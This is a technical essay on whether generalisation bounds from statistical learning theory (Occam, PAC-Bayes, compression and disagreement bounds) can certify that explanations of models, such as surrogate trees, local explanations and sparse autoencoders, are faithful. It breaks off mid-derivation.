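# Can statistical learning theory bounds define what counts as a faithful explanation?

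## What a risk bound says and what "faithful" has meant

An explanation of a machine-learning model is a simplified account of how the model gets from its inputs to its outputs. It may be a list of the input features that mattered, a small decision tree that imitates a large network, a diagram of the internal components behind some behaviour, or a sentence of English. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model actually does. An unfaithful explanation can still look convincing and mislead people who rely on it. For example, an auditor might wrongly clear a credit-scoring model because its explanation never mentions race.

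There is no agreed test for whether an explanation is faithful. Some proposals take one from statistical learning theory, which studies how far a model's performance on a sample carries over to new inputs. The theory yields risk bounds, upper limits on error that hold with a stated probability. Under these proposals, an explanation is faithful when it supports a good enough bound. Whether this can work depends on what a risk bound guarantees and on which of several things people mean by "faithful".

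### Risk bounds

Suppose inputs come from a fixed distribution, such as the photographs people upload to a website, and a predictor f labels each one. A loss function scores the labels. The simplest is the 0–1 loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The population risk R(f) is the expected loss on a new input from the distribution. Under the 0–1 loss, it is the probability that the next answer is wrong. We can't compute R(f) without knowing the distribution, but we can compute the empirical risk R̂(f), which is the average loss on the n examples we have. A risk bound uses R̂(f) to limit how large R(f) is likely to be.

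For a single predictor that somebody fixed before looking at the sample, Hoeffding's inequality is enough. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the examples are independent, then with probability at least 1 − δ

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

The first term on the right is the predictor's error rate on the sample. The second allows for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. It shrinks as the sample grows and rises slowly as the required confidence increases (that is, as δ gets smaller). With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the second term is 0.012, so a predictor that errs on 5% of the sample errs on at most 6.2% of the population. This bound fails for at most one in twenty samples.

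Training breaks the condition that the predictor is chosen before the sample. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, describes this problem in terms of bad datasets. Each predictor has some bad datasets, on which it performs much better than it does on the population. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that these are rare for any one predictor, but doesn't identify them. A training algorithm picks its predictor after seeing the sample, and may well pick one for which that sample is bad. If a million predictors guess at random on 20 yes/no examples, about one will get all 20 right, though its population risk is still one half.

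The Occam bound deals with this by charging each candidate for its place in the crowd. Before seeing the data, one fixes a code that gives every predictor h in the class its own string of bits, of length L(h), such that no string is the beginning of another. One then divides the permitted failure probability δ among the candidates and gives h the share δ·2^(−L(h)). A theorem known as Kraft's inequality ensures that the numbers 2^(−L(h)) add up to at most 1, so the shares add up to at most δ. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each candidate with its own share gives a bound that holds for all of them at once:

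R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

The only new term is L(h) ln 2, which accounts for having chosen h after seeing the data. Describing each of the million guessers takes about 20 bits, so the penalty on 20 examples is 0.65. The lucky guesser with the perfect score therefore gets an error bound of 0.65, which is rightly worse than a coin toss.

Suppose there are 10,000 samples, with 95% confidence and the 0–1 loss. The penalty is about 0.06 for a predictor with a 100-bit code and about 0.59 for one with a 10,000-bit code. On a balanced yes/no task, an uninformed guesser has a risk of 0.5, so the second predictor's bound is useless even if it made no mistakes on the sample. A bound is non-vacuous if it is lower than the uninformed guesser's risk, and vacuous otherwise. In this example, a predictor with a code longer than about 7,200 bits cannot have a non-vacuous bound, however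 well it fits the data.

The PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extends the idea to predictors without a natural code, such as networks with real-valued weights. It concerns a randomised predictor, which draws its weights afresh from a distribution Q each time it makes a prediction. One fixes a prior distribution P over the weights before seeing the data, and training may then arrive at any Q. In the form that García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, trace back to earlier work, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q, that

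R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n )

R(Q) and R̂(Q) are the two risks averaged over draws of the weights from Q. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from P, and is zero if the data changed nothing. The logarithmic term again comes from requiring the bound to hold with high probability, and is slightly larger than before. Nagarajan reads the divergence as a measure of how much the predictor depends on its sample, since a Q that stays close to P cannot have absorbed much of the sample's accidental detail. If Q puts all its probability on one predictor h, and P gave that predictor probability 2^(−L(h)), the divergence equals L(h) ln 2 and the bound matches the Occam bound except for the logarithmic term.

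The square root makes these formulas easier to use but loosens the limit. García-Pérez and colleagues start from a sharper inequality, which one usually has to solve numerically and which helps most when the empirical risk is small. If the 100-bit predictor made no mistakes on its 10,000 samples, the sharper version lowers the limit from 0.06 to below 0.01. For the 10,000-bit predictor with no mistakes, it gives 0.50, the error rate of random guessing. The limit is this high because 10,000 bits are enough to write down all 10,000 yes/no answers, so a code of that length might contain nothing else.

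All three bounds assume that the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as future inputs. If that distribution changes, the guarantee no longer holds and someone has to compute a new one.

### Short codes and held-out data

Compressing a network tightens the bound by reducing L(h). Counting 16 bits for each of a billion weights would probably make the bound useless, but L(h) only has to be the length of the shortest code that one can exhibit. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) point out in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* that any compression scheme amounts to a prior, because it gives short codes to the models that its designer considers likely. One can therefore train a network, compress it with an existing tool, and use the compressed size in bits to compute the bound.

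The code may also use anything that was fixed before the sample was drawn. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) fine-tune language models that classify other models' answers as safe or unsafe. They treat the original pre-trained model as part of the decoder, so only the adjustment needs to be encoded, not the billions of original weights. In their smallest setting for Llama Guard 3 8B, a safety classifier with 32 layers, the adjustment takes 64 bits, and the scale factors needed to decode it take another 512, 16 for each layer. Sharing one scale factor across all layers reduces the total from 576 bits to 80. With 792 samples, the size of their smallest dataset, this reduces the penalty in the simple Occam formula from 0.50 to 0.19.

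Anyone with spare labelled data can get a guarantee more easily by holding out some examples, training on the rest, and applying Hoeffding's inequality to the finished predictor on the held-out examples. The predictor does not depend on those examples, so the bound does not include its code length. With 10,000 held-out examples, the penalty is 0.012 for a predictor of any size, compared with 0.06 and 0.59 in the worked example. The advantage is smaller when labels are scarce, because held-out examples cannot be used for training. Lamb and colleagues compared the two approaches on four safety datasets and found their compression bound tighter when they held out only a small fraction of the examples, by up to 0.27 on the smallest dataset. The held-out bound became tighter at around 10% held out on the two small datasets and 1% on a larger one. On the largest, the two bounds stayed within 0.03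 of each other.

The held-out bound has no connection to the predictor's structure. Nagarajan objects that it does not help explain why a network generalises, since it establishes only that a network which did well on some unseen data will do well on more of it. Lamb and colleagues likewise point out that an adjustment of a thousand bits and one of a million bits get the same held-out guarantee if they make the same number of errors. This is not a defect for somebody who only wants to know the error rate, but it is a serious one for somebody who hopes that a bound will vindicate an explanation, because an explanation is a claim about structure.

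### Non-vacuous bounds for neural networks

For a long time the structural bounds had little practical use. Classical versions tie the penalty to the flexibility of the whole class of predictors, and neural networks are flexible enough to fit random labels. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, note that on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, 72 units in the first layer already make such a bound vacuous. They returned to a method that John Langford and Rich Caruana had tried in 2001 on networks with two hidden units. Starting from the trained weights, they used gradient descent to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound itself, looking for a broad distribution Q of nearby weights that kept the error low. On a two-class version of MNIST, this gave error bounds of 16–22% for randomised networks with far more weights than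 training examples, while held-out data gave about 3% for the same task. The bounds were loose but well below 50%, and apparently the first nonvacuous ones for networks of modern size.

A year later, Zhou and colleagues used compression to obtain a non-vacuous bound for ImageNet, a much harder image-classification benchmark. Language models took longer. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) had to solve two problems. The words in a text depend on one another, so they counted whole documents as the independent examples. The bounds also require a loss with a maximum, but the usual loss for a language model, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token (a word or piece of a word), has none. They mixed a small uniform share into the model's predictions, which keeps every probability above a minimum and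 so limits the loss. To get short codes, they trained models from scratch so that only a low-dimensional adjustment to the random starting weights had to be stored. They obtained an Occam bound below the guessing level for models with over 800 million parameters.

Lotfi and colleagues call a bound vacuous if it exceeds the level of random guessing, which for a vocabulary of V tokens is log₂ V bits per token, or an error rate of 1 − 1/V for the top guess. With 50,000 tokens, these thresholds are 15.6 bits and 99.998%.

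In a 2024 follow-up, Lotfi and several co-authors moved from documents to single tokens, which are far more numerous. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened that token-level bound by making the leading part of the penalty proportional to the code length per token instead of its square root, which helps whenever that ratio is small. As of July 2026, the best bounds for billion-parameter language models come from Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*. Their method encodes a training run instead of the finished weights. A student model generates candidate training examples, a stronger teacher selects among them, and the code records only the selections. The bounds beat those from storing each weight in 4 bits, even on the generous assumption that such rounding does no harm, and they tighten as models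 grow.

Lamb and colleagues' result is the easiest to interpret because it uses the plain 0–1 loss. On a dataset of about 300,000 prompts and responses, their five safety classifiers with the shortest codes have certified error rates of 16.9% to 22.6% and measured test error rates of 16.2% to 21.3%. On the dataset with 792 samples, one of the classifiers has a certified rate of 39.4% and a measured rate of 20.4%. Ordinarily fine-tuned classifiers have codes of roughly a million bits or more, and their certified error rate is 100% in every case, which makes the bound vacuous. Yet on the large dataset they are more accurate, with a measured error rate of about 14%. A vacuous bound may therefore only mean that nobody has found a short code for the predictor, and is no sign that the predictor is bad.

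A compression bound's guarantee applies to the compressed predictor, the one that the code describes. Qiu and colleagues certify the student, not the teacher it learned from. Lamb and colleagues certify the rounded-off classifier, which suits their purpose because they would use that version. To extend the guarantee to the original model, one needs to know how closely the compressed predictor follows it. An explanation also stands in for a model, and how closely it follows the model is one of the things that people mean by faithfulness.

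### Three senses of "faithful"

The senses differ even for a very small network with three inputs, a, b and c, each 0 or 1. The first layer has one unit that computes "a or b" and another that computes "a and b". The second layer subtracts "a and b" from "a or b", giving a value u that is 1 exactly when a and b differ. The last layer outputs 1 when u and c differ, so the network outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1.

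Behavioural faithfulness is agreement between the outputs of the explanation and those of the model. The explanation "the network compares b with c, and then compares the result with a" matches the network's output on all eight possible inputs, so its behavioural faithfulness is perfect. The explanation "the network outputs 1 when a and b differ" is wrong whenever c is 1, so its behavioural faithfulness depends on how often that happens. If c is 1 only once in a hundred cases, the explanation agrees with the network 99% of the time.

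Risk bounds apply directly to this sense if we treat the network's output as the correct label and count each disagreement as a loss of 1. The population risk of the explanation is then the probability that it disagrees with the network on a new input. If someone tests 10,000 random inputs and finds 100 disagreements, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 2.2% on the true disagreement rate, with 95% confidence. This risk doesn't depend on whether the network's outputs are actually true, so a faithful explanation of a bad model will reproduce its mistakes.

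Causal faithfulness is agreement between the explanation and the model when somebody changes matching internal parts of both. Go back to the explanation that compares b with c first, and call its intermediate result v. The natural match for v in the network is u. Feed in a = 1, b = 0, c = 0. Both give the output 1, with u at 1 and v at 0. Now force u and v to 0. The network compares 0 with c and outputs 0. In the explanation nothing has changed, since v was 0 already, and it still outputs 1. A perfect record on outputs did not prevent the explanation from having the order of operations wrong. An explanation that compares a with b first passes this test for every input and every setting of u. (Researchers often use a refined version, the interchange intervention, which takes the new internal value from a run on some other input.)

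The result depends on which parts one matches. Suppose the explanation that starts with a and b also claims that u comes from two checks, "a without b" and "b without a", and that u is 1 if either succeeds. This claim always gives the right u, and it passes every test that alters only u. But the network computes "a or b" and "a and b" instead. When a = b = 1, both of those units are 1, while both of the claimed checks are 0.

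The third sense, a match with the model's step-by-step internal computation, would catch this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this sense explanatory faithfulness and contrast it with the behavioural kind. They define an explanation as faithful over a distribution of inputs to the extent that the intermediate values it implies at each layer are close to the model's activations there. For the small network, only the account with "or", "and", subtraction and the final comparison qualifies.

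Matching the network's values at every step does not by itself guarantee causal faithfulness. Suppose the network also has a spare unit w that compares b with c, and no later layer reads w. Someone could describe every unit correctly, including w, but then claim that the output comes from comparing w with a. This account gives the right value for every unit, and the right output, on all eight inputs. But if w is flipped, the account predicts a different output, while the network's output stays the same. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rule out such cases with a separate requirement that explanations in this field be causal and mechanistic. The example still shows that the second and third senses are different, and that neither is simply a stricter version of the other.

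Plausibility, the degree to which an explanation convinces a human reader, is different from all of these. Most people who saw the small network's outputs would say that it counts the ones and checks whether the count is odd. That is how a person would do it, and it predicts every output, but no unit in the network holds a count. The correct account, "or" minus "and", looks strange by comparison. If we ask readers which explanation they prefer, we learn about the readers rather than the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn of "just-so stories" that give only an illusion of understanding. They doubt that making explanations shorter solves this, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

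### A strong claim and a weak claim

The idea that risk bounds can settle whether an explanation is faithful has a strong and a weak form. The strong form defines faithfulness in terms of the bound. On this view, an explanation is faithful if a risk bound obtained through it is non-vacuous, or meets a stricter threshold set in advance, and there is no further fact about faithfulness that could make the bound right or wrong.

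Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, come closest to holding this view. They study sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a language model's internal activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. They replace the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and use the altered model to bound the original model's risk. If the bound is below the loss of a uniform guesser, they count the representation as faithful in what they call a predictive sense. This sense covers the model's predictive behaviour and leaves open whether any single feature has a causal role or makes sense to a person. They grant that a plain Hoeffding bound on the original model would be tighter, but they don't use it because it doesn't involve the autoencoder and so can't show whether the representation is any good.

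On the weak form, a bound is evidence that an explanation is faithful, and faithfulness itself is something else, perhaps causal agreement or a match of internal steps. Zhou and colleagues describe most generalisation bounds similarly. They say such bounds are usually much too loose to measure a network's error, but are useful as "qualitative evidence" that some property, in their case compressibility, is relevant to it. They were writing about why networks generalise, not about explanation, but the reasoning transfers easily enough. Evidence of this sort can be strong or weak, and other evidence can outweigh it.

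The explanation that compares b with c first shows why the choice between the strong and weak forms matters. It always gives the same output as the small network, and it mirrors the explanation that compares a with b first, so a sensible code will give the two the same length. The sample size is also the same, so every quantity in the Occam bound is equal for both. On the strong form, this makes them equally faithful, and no further test is needed. On the weak form, the bound supports both equally, but judging their faithfulness still requires setting u to 0 and observing what the network does.

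## The view that faithfulness is guaranteed agreement on unseen inputs

The oldest form of the proposal treats an explanation as a surrogate, a separate and simpler model that imitates the original. Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik extracted decision trees from trained neural networks in 1995, and trees are still the usual choice because a reader can follow an input down the tree one question at a time. On this view, the tree is faithful if its outputs match the network's, including on inputs not used to build it. A risk bound can certify this property, called behavioural faithfulness.

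The strictest version of this view requires an explanation to give the same answer as the model on every possible input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes a "born-again trees" algorithm that meets this standard by turning an ensemble of decision trees into the smallest single tree that computes the same function. Nobody can check every input to a large neural network, so most work requires only agreement with high probability on inputs from a stated distribution.

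### How many inputs certify agreement

Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, call this probability the probabilistic fidelity of an explanation h to a model t:

Fid(h, t) = P[ h(x) = t(x) ], for x drawn from the stated distribution

Plain fidelity is the proportion of a fixed set of examples on which the explanation h agrees with the model. Probabilistic fidelity is the probability that they agree on an input drawn from the population, which equals one minus the population risk of h when the model's outputs serve as the labels.

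Suppose there are N candidate surrogates, and a search finds one that matches the model on all m sampled inputs. Call a candidate bad if it disagrees with the model on more than a fraction ε of the population. A bad candidate matches the model on one random input with probability below 1 − ε, and on all m of them with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most N bad candidates, so the chance that any of them survives is at most N·e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ gives

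m ≥ ( ln N + ln(1/δ) ) / ε

A tree over 20 yes/no features that asks two questions on every path has 20 choices for the top question, 20 for each of the two questions below it, and two labels for each of the four leaves, so there are N = 20³ × 2⁴ = 128,000 possible trees. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the formula gives 296 inputs. A tree that matches the model on all of them agrees with it on at least 95% of the population, with 95% confidence. With three questions per path, there are about 330 billion possible trees, but the formula gives only about twice as many inputs, 591.

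A perfect match is rare in practice. If the tree may make mistakes on the sample, Hoeffding's inequality applies instead, and the ε in the denominator becomes 2τ², where τ is the allowed gap between the sample and population disagreement rates. The two-question trees then require 2,952 inputs for τ = 0.05. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2025) uses a sample size from the same theory to estimate how often each candidate tree is correct. Surrogates with real-valued weights can need far more inputs. For linear explanations that use at most 5 of 100 features, the theorem of Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* requires about 2.9 million samples to keep the error within 0.1 at 95% confidence. They call the constants conservative and find that far fewer samples are enough in practice.

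A held-out test is easier still, because the model itself supplies the labels and no one has to collect them. If a finished surrogate of any size agrees with the model on all 60 of 60 fresh inputs, the same 95% guarantee follows, since ln(20)/0.05 is 59.9.

### Decision trees from BERT

Ozaki and colleagues applied the sample-size approach to four language models that fill in a missing word in a sentence, the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. Each test sentence described a person by period of birth, place of birth and occupation, with the opening pronoun left blank. They combined five periods, nine places and eight occupations into 360 sentences, which they encoded with 22 yes/no features. The label was the pronoun the model predicted, "he" or "she".

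Their theorem covers trees that make up to k mistakes on the sample. The required number of inputs grows with k, because a bad tree then has more ways to pass. They set ε at 0.2 and δ at 0.1, so the target was 80% agreement with 90% confidence. The required sample ranged from 124 sentences, for trees with three questions and no mistakes, to 546, for trees with 18 questions and up to 15 mistakes. All the trees had a training error below 0.2, but a tree needed 18 questions to match the sample perfectly.

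Occupation was the most relevant feature. The rule that a nurse is female made up half of the most frequent rules in the trees, and rules that industrialists, footballers and boxers are male accounted for another 46%. An earlier study that extracted rules from the same models by a different method also found occupational gender bias.

The statistical guarantee adds little to this finding. There are only 360 sentences, so querying the model on all of them would give the exact agreement rate, with no δ and fewer queries than the larger settings require. The 80% threshold is also low. If a model says "she" only of nurses, a tree with no splits that always answers "he" agrees with it on 315 of the 360 sentences, or 87.5%. The design of the sentences supports the nurse rule better. Every occupation appears with every place and period, so occupation cannot be standing in for either of them.

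The theorem also assumes that some tree in the class matches the model's behaviour exactly, which is unlikely for a language model. The derivation above does not need this assumption. If no tree in the class fits the model, the search finds none that qualifies.

### When a small surrogate exists

In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) ask when a small decision tree that approximates a classifier exists. They consider only trees built from a fixed class of simple questions, such as "is the input on this side of a given line?" A classifier is approximable if, for every input distribution and every ε above zero, some finite tree disagrees with it on at most a fraction ε of inputs. It is interpretable if the depth of the tree has a limit that depends on ε but not on the distribution. For each distribution, this limit only has to hold once ε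 is small enough.

Their example is a classifier that labels points inside a disk as positive. If trees can split the data only along vertical lines, no tree can separate two points on the same vertical line, so the disk is not approximable. If the lines can run in any direction, the disk is approximable, but the required tree depth grows without limit as the data concentrate near the edge of the disk. If no data fall in a gap around the disk, the outline of a polygon fits inside the gap, and one tree of fixed depth classifies every point correctly.

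The main theorem is that these three cases are the only ones, provided the class of questions has limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension). If any limit of the permitted kind exists, a constant depth is enough for every accuracy and every distribution, so the trees need not deepen as the required accuracy rises. The proof starts from trees of some fixed depth that do better than chance by a fixed margin under every distribution. A majority vote among a fixed number of them classifies every point in any finite set correctly, and the vote can be written as one deeper tree.

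A constant depth can still be large. On 20 yes/no inputs, a tree that tests all 20 can compute anything, so every classifier falls into the constant-depth case. For a classifier that outputs 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1, a larger counterpart of the three-input network in the previous section, an exact tree needs 20 levels and about a million leaves. If the inputs are independent coin tosses, any tree that tests fewer than 20 inputs on each path agrees with this classifier exactly half the time, because a single untested input can flip the answer. A chain of 19 comparisons describes the same classifier in a few lines. Whether a small faithful surrogate exists therefore depends on the language of the explanation as well as on the model. Bressan and colleagues also leave aside the computation needed to find the tree, which may be large even when a small tree exists.

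### Local explanations

If no small tree imitates the whole model, it may still be possible to explain a single prediction. In *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) look for a certificate, which is a small set of the input's features such that a random input with the same values for those features gets the same label with probability at least 1 − ε. Their algorithm follows one path through a surrogate tree that may be far too large to build, and uses the features along that path as the certificate. The guarantee holds for most inputs drawn uniformly at random, and the size of the certificate depends on how complicated the model is on average.

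A local explanation has to provide information about the model's behavior across a region. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some of the model behaviors that were plausible beforehand. By this standard, the gradient at a point is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. It becomes informative if we already know that the model changes slowly and has little curvature.

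LIME, a widely used method, explains a model's behavior in a region by sampling perturbed inputs around the one of interest and fitting a simple function to the model's outputs there. It can draw as many samples as needed, so overfitting is not a serious worry. MAPLE instead reuses one finite set of real data for every explanation, giving nearby points more weight, so its explanations may fit those points but fail on others.

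Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, bound this failure. Let f be the model and g_x′ the simple function that explains it around a point x′. Draw a realistic input x, borrow the explanation from a random neighbour x′, and compare its output at x with the model's. The average squared difference is the mirrored neighbourhood fidelity, or MNF:

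MNF = E[ ( f(x) − g_x′(x) )² ]

Despite its name, lower values are better. The bound on explanations says that, with high probability over a sample S of m inputs,

test MNF ≤ train MNF + O( ρ_S · R · ln m )

Train MNF is the same average over the inputs in S. R is the Rademacher complexity of the simple functions, which measures how well they can fit random noise and typically shrinks like 1/√m. The disjointedness factor ρ_S measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap. If pᵢ is the probability density of neighbours around the i-th sample point, then

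ρ_S = ∫ √( (1/m) Σᵢ pᵢ(x′)² ) dx′

ρ_S is 1 when all the neighbourhoods coincide and √m when none of them overlap. When none overlap, ρ_S cancels the shrinking of R, so more data no longer help. Wide neighbourhoods keep ρ_S low but are harder for a simple function to fit, so train MNF rises.

Li and colleagues prove a second bound, on the model's own error against the true answers y:

E[ ( f(x) − y )² ] ≤ 4 · (training error) + 2 · (test MNF) + 4 · (train MNF) + O( B · ρ_S · R · ln m )

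where B limits the size of the outputs. Nagarajan and Li (2021), in *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability*, sum it up as saying that a model which is easier to approximate locally generalises better. Only the bound on explanations concerns faithfulness. In the bound on model error, the fit of the explanations is an ingredient and the model's accuracy is the conclusion. A model that is simple and wrong could have perfectly faithful explanations, yet the bound on its error would be high because its training error is high.

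In experiments on standard regression datasets, Li and colleagues found that at some moderate neighbourhood widths, ρ_S grew roughly like m^0.2 without a sharp rise in MNF. At that rate, ρ_S is about 6 for 10,000 points, while its maximum is 100. The gap between train and test MNF mostly narrowed as the neighbourhoods widened, as the theory predicts. They concede that for images and other high-dimensional data, practical neighbourhoods may hardly overlap, which makes the bounds trivial.

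Their guarantee is also an average, so agreement can still be poor at the input the user asked about. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) tested LIME on 250 inputs from Adult, a census dataset. The surrogate did much worse near the explained input than across the whole neighbourhood, because most of the sampled points lay farther away.

Koriche and colleagues limit this problem by requiring the linear explanation to match the model exactly at the input of interest. They then consider only inputs to which the explanation gives the same score as that input, and measure how far the model's outputs for them differ from its output for the input of interest. This error is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times the average error over the neighbourhood, where k is the number of features used and σ controls how tight the neighbourhood is. With five features, the factor is 4.8 at σ = 1 and 1.3 at σ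 = 3.

### Certificates from disagreement

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, use agreement for another purpose. They want to certify the risk of a large network that has no useful bound of its own. Whenever the network f gives a wrong answer, a surrogate h either gives a wrong answer too or disagrees with f. So

R(f) ≤ R(h) + P[ f(x) ≠ h(x) ]

The surrogate comes from a family with good risk bounds, and these bound R(h). The other term, the disagreement rate, can be bounded by counting disagreements on m unlabelled inputs and applying an exact binomial limit to the count. For the earlier case of 100 disagreements in 10,000 inputs, this limit is about 1.2%, well below the 2.2% from Hoeffding's inequality.

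The experiments used three kinds of surrogate: networks that depend on only a small part of the training data (sample compression), networks with short codes (model compression), and randomised networks with a PAC-Bayes bound. The targets were a small network for MNIST digits and a larger one for CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes.

| Source of the surrogate's own bound | Certified error, MNIST | Certified error, CIFAR-10 |
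| --- | --- | --- |
| Sample compression, random subset | 1.78% | 17.36% |
| Sample compression, Pick-To-Learn algorithm | 3.88% | 57.13% |
| Model compression | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Measured test error of the target | 0.50% | 5.84% |

The best earlier bound they could compute for the unmodified targets was 86.55% on MNIST and 90.58% on CIFAR-10, close to the 90% error of random guessing. The random subset did best because the training examples outside it act as a held-out test set for the surrogate.

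The disagreement term is the useful part for testing faithfulness. For the model-compression surrogate on CIFAR-10, the surrogate's own error bound is 20.15% and the target's is 35.06%, so disagreement contributes about 15 points. This would certify roughly 85% agreement for the surrogate, and 99% for its MNIST counterpart. A small gap between the surrogate's and target's risks would not be enough to show faithfulness, because two classifiers that each err on 10% of images, but never on the same ones, have equal risk and disagree on 20%.

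These surrogates are neural networks, and several have the same architecture as the target. They would pass an agreement test as faithful explanations, though they are no easier to read than the original. The test needs a separate requirement that people can understand the surrogate.

A surrogate can also agree closely with a model without capturing what makes the model worth explaining. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found surrogates that fitted a regression network closely but failed to recover its advantage over simpler models. Several predicted the real outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. These surrogates may still be faithful, since they were built to imitate the network, but a user could not rely on them to show what the network had learned from the data.

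### Features that always coincide

The main objection applies even when agreement is perfect. Suppose a lender's model rejects every applicant from a certain ethnic group and accepts everyone else. In the lender's data, everyone in the group lives in the northern district, and nobody else does. A surrogate that rejects applicants from the northern district and accepts everyone else makes the same decision as the model on every applicant, so the disagreement rate is zero.

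A check on 10,000 applicants would find no disagreements and certify a disagreement rate below 0.03%. Checking a million would lower the bound to 0.0003%. These bounds are correct, but the surrogate is still wrong about which feature the model uses. No tighter bound could reveal this, because the disagreement rate is zero. A penalty for code length would not help either, just as it could not separate the two mirrored explanations of the small network. If people later move so that 10% of applicants are group members living elsewhere or outsiders living in the north, the disagreement rate rises to 10%.

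Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that an explanation can always agree with a model while using a different feature. In their example, two numerical features are always equal, the model checks the sign of one, and the explanation checks the sign of the other. To test how such explanations affect trust, they built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, then produced three explanations that agreed with it on 97.3% to 98.9% of test cases. Forty-one law students each saw either the model or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Only 9.1% of those who saw the model said yes, compared with 88% of those who saw an explanation that left out race and gender and cited prior jail terms and missed court dates. Among those who saw the explanation that kept race and gender, 10% said yes, so the difference came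 from which features the explanation showed and not from the level of agreement. The groups had only about ten people each, but the gap is very large.

The opposite mistake is also possible. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) warns that an explanation may rely on race when the model does not, which would lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that the model uses race.

One reply is that some uses require only agreement. The district rule can forecast how many applicants the lender will reject next month, as long as the population stays the same, and it can tell an auditor what share of each ethnic group the model rejects. Agreement can also be enough when replacing one model with another. Bazinet and colleagues compared two language models with compressed copies that store each weight in 4 bits. For each model, the better copy had a disagreement bound of about 2%, which is all a company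 needs if it wants a cheaper model with the same behaviour. But an auditor who asks whether the model uses ethnicity will get the wrong answer from the district rule, however well it agrees with the model.

Another reply is to test on inputs that separate features that normally occur together. A made-up applicant from the group who lives in the south would expose the district rule, and the BERT sentences mix their features this way. But made-up inputs may be unlike any the model will receive. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* treats the validity of such inputs as a separate check from agreement, and Li and colleagues designed MNF around realistic inputs partly because models can behave erratically on unrealistic ones. In the lender's data, though, ethnicity and district always match on realistic inputs.

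## The view that a representation is faithful if it carries a non-vacuous risk bound

In June 2026, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal proposed a faithfulness test for a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations at one layer of a model. Unlike a surrogate, which imitates a model from the outside, the reconstruction is a simplification made inside the model. They count it as faithful to the model's predictions if it yields a non-vacuous bound on the model's risk.

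### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called the token's activation, which every layer updates. A single number is often hard to interpret because it may be high for several unrelated concepts. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) gives the usual explanation, which is that a model represents more concepts than the list has numbers, so it spreads each concept over many numbers and the concepts overlap.

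A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to separate them again. Its encoder converts an activation z, which has d numbers, into m feature values, where m is much larger than d:

c = σ( z·W_enc + b_enc )

The function σ turns many of the values into zeros. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the values that are left:

ẑ = c·W_dec + b_dec

Each row of the matrix W_dec is a direction that belongs to one feature. The reconstruction ẑ is therefore (apart from the constant b_dec) a weighted sum of a few directions from a dictionary of m. In the basic design, training minimises

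‖z − ẑ‖² + λ·‖c‖₁

The first part is the reconstruction error, and the second is the total size of the feature values. A larger λ leaves fewer features active, which makes the result easier to read but loses more of the original activation. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal take SAEs that others have trained and enforce sparsity more bluntly, by keeping the 64 largest feature values for each token and setting the rest to zero.

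To find out what a feature stands for, researchers look at the texts that activate it most or the output words it makes more likely. In an example from Shu and colleagues, one feature is strongly active on a passage about cooking starch and makes words such as "food" and "product" more likely.

A small reconstruction error does not guarantee that the model will behave the same way, because later layers may depend on the missing part. The standard practice is therefore to replace z with ẑ, run the later layers, and measure the change in the model's loss. The model with this replacement is called the patched model. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal use the comparison between the patched and original models to derive a guarantee about new text.

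### Deriving the certificate

The derivation uses the smoothing from Lotfi and colleagues to limit the loss. If the model gives the next token probability p, the smoothed probability is (1 − α)p + α/V, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of this probability, averaged over the tokens of a sequence. With α = 1/2, smoothing adds at most one bit to the loss. Lotfi and colleagues show that the distance between the lowest and highest possible loss is

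Δ = log₂( 1 + (1 − α)V/α )

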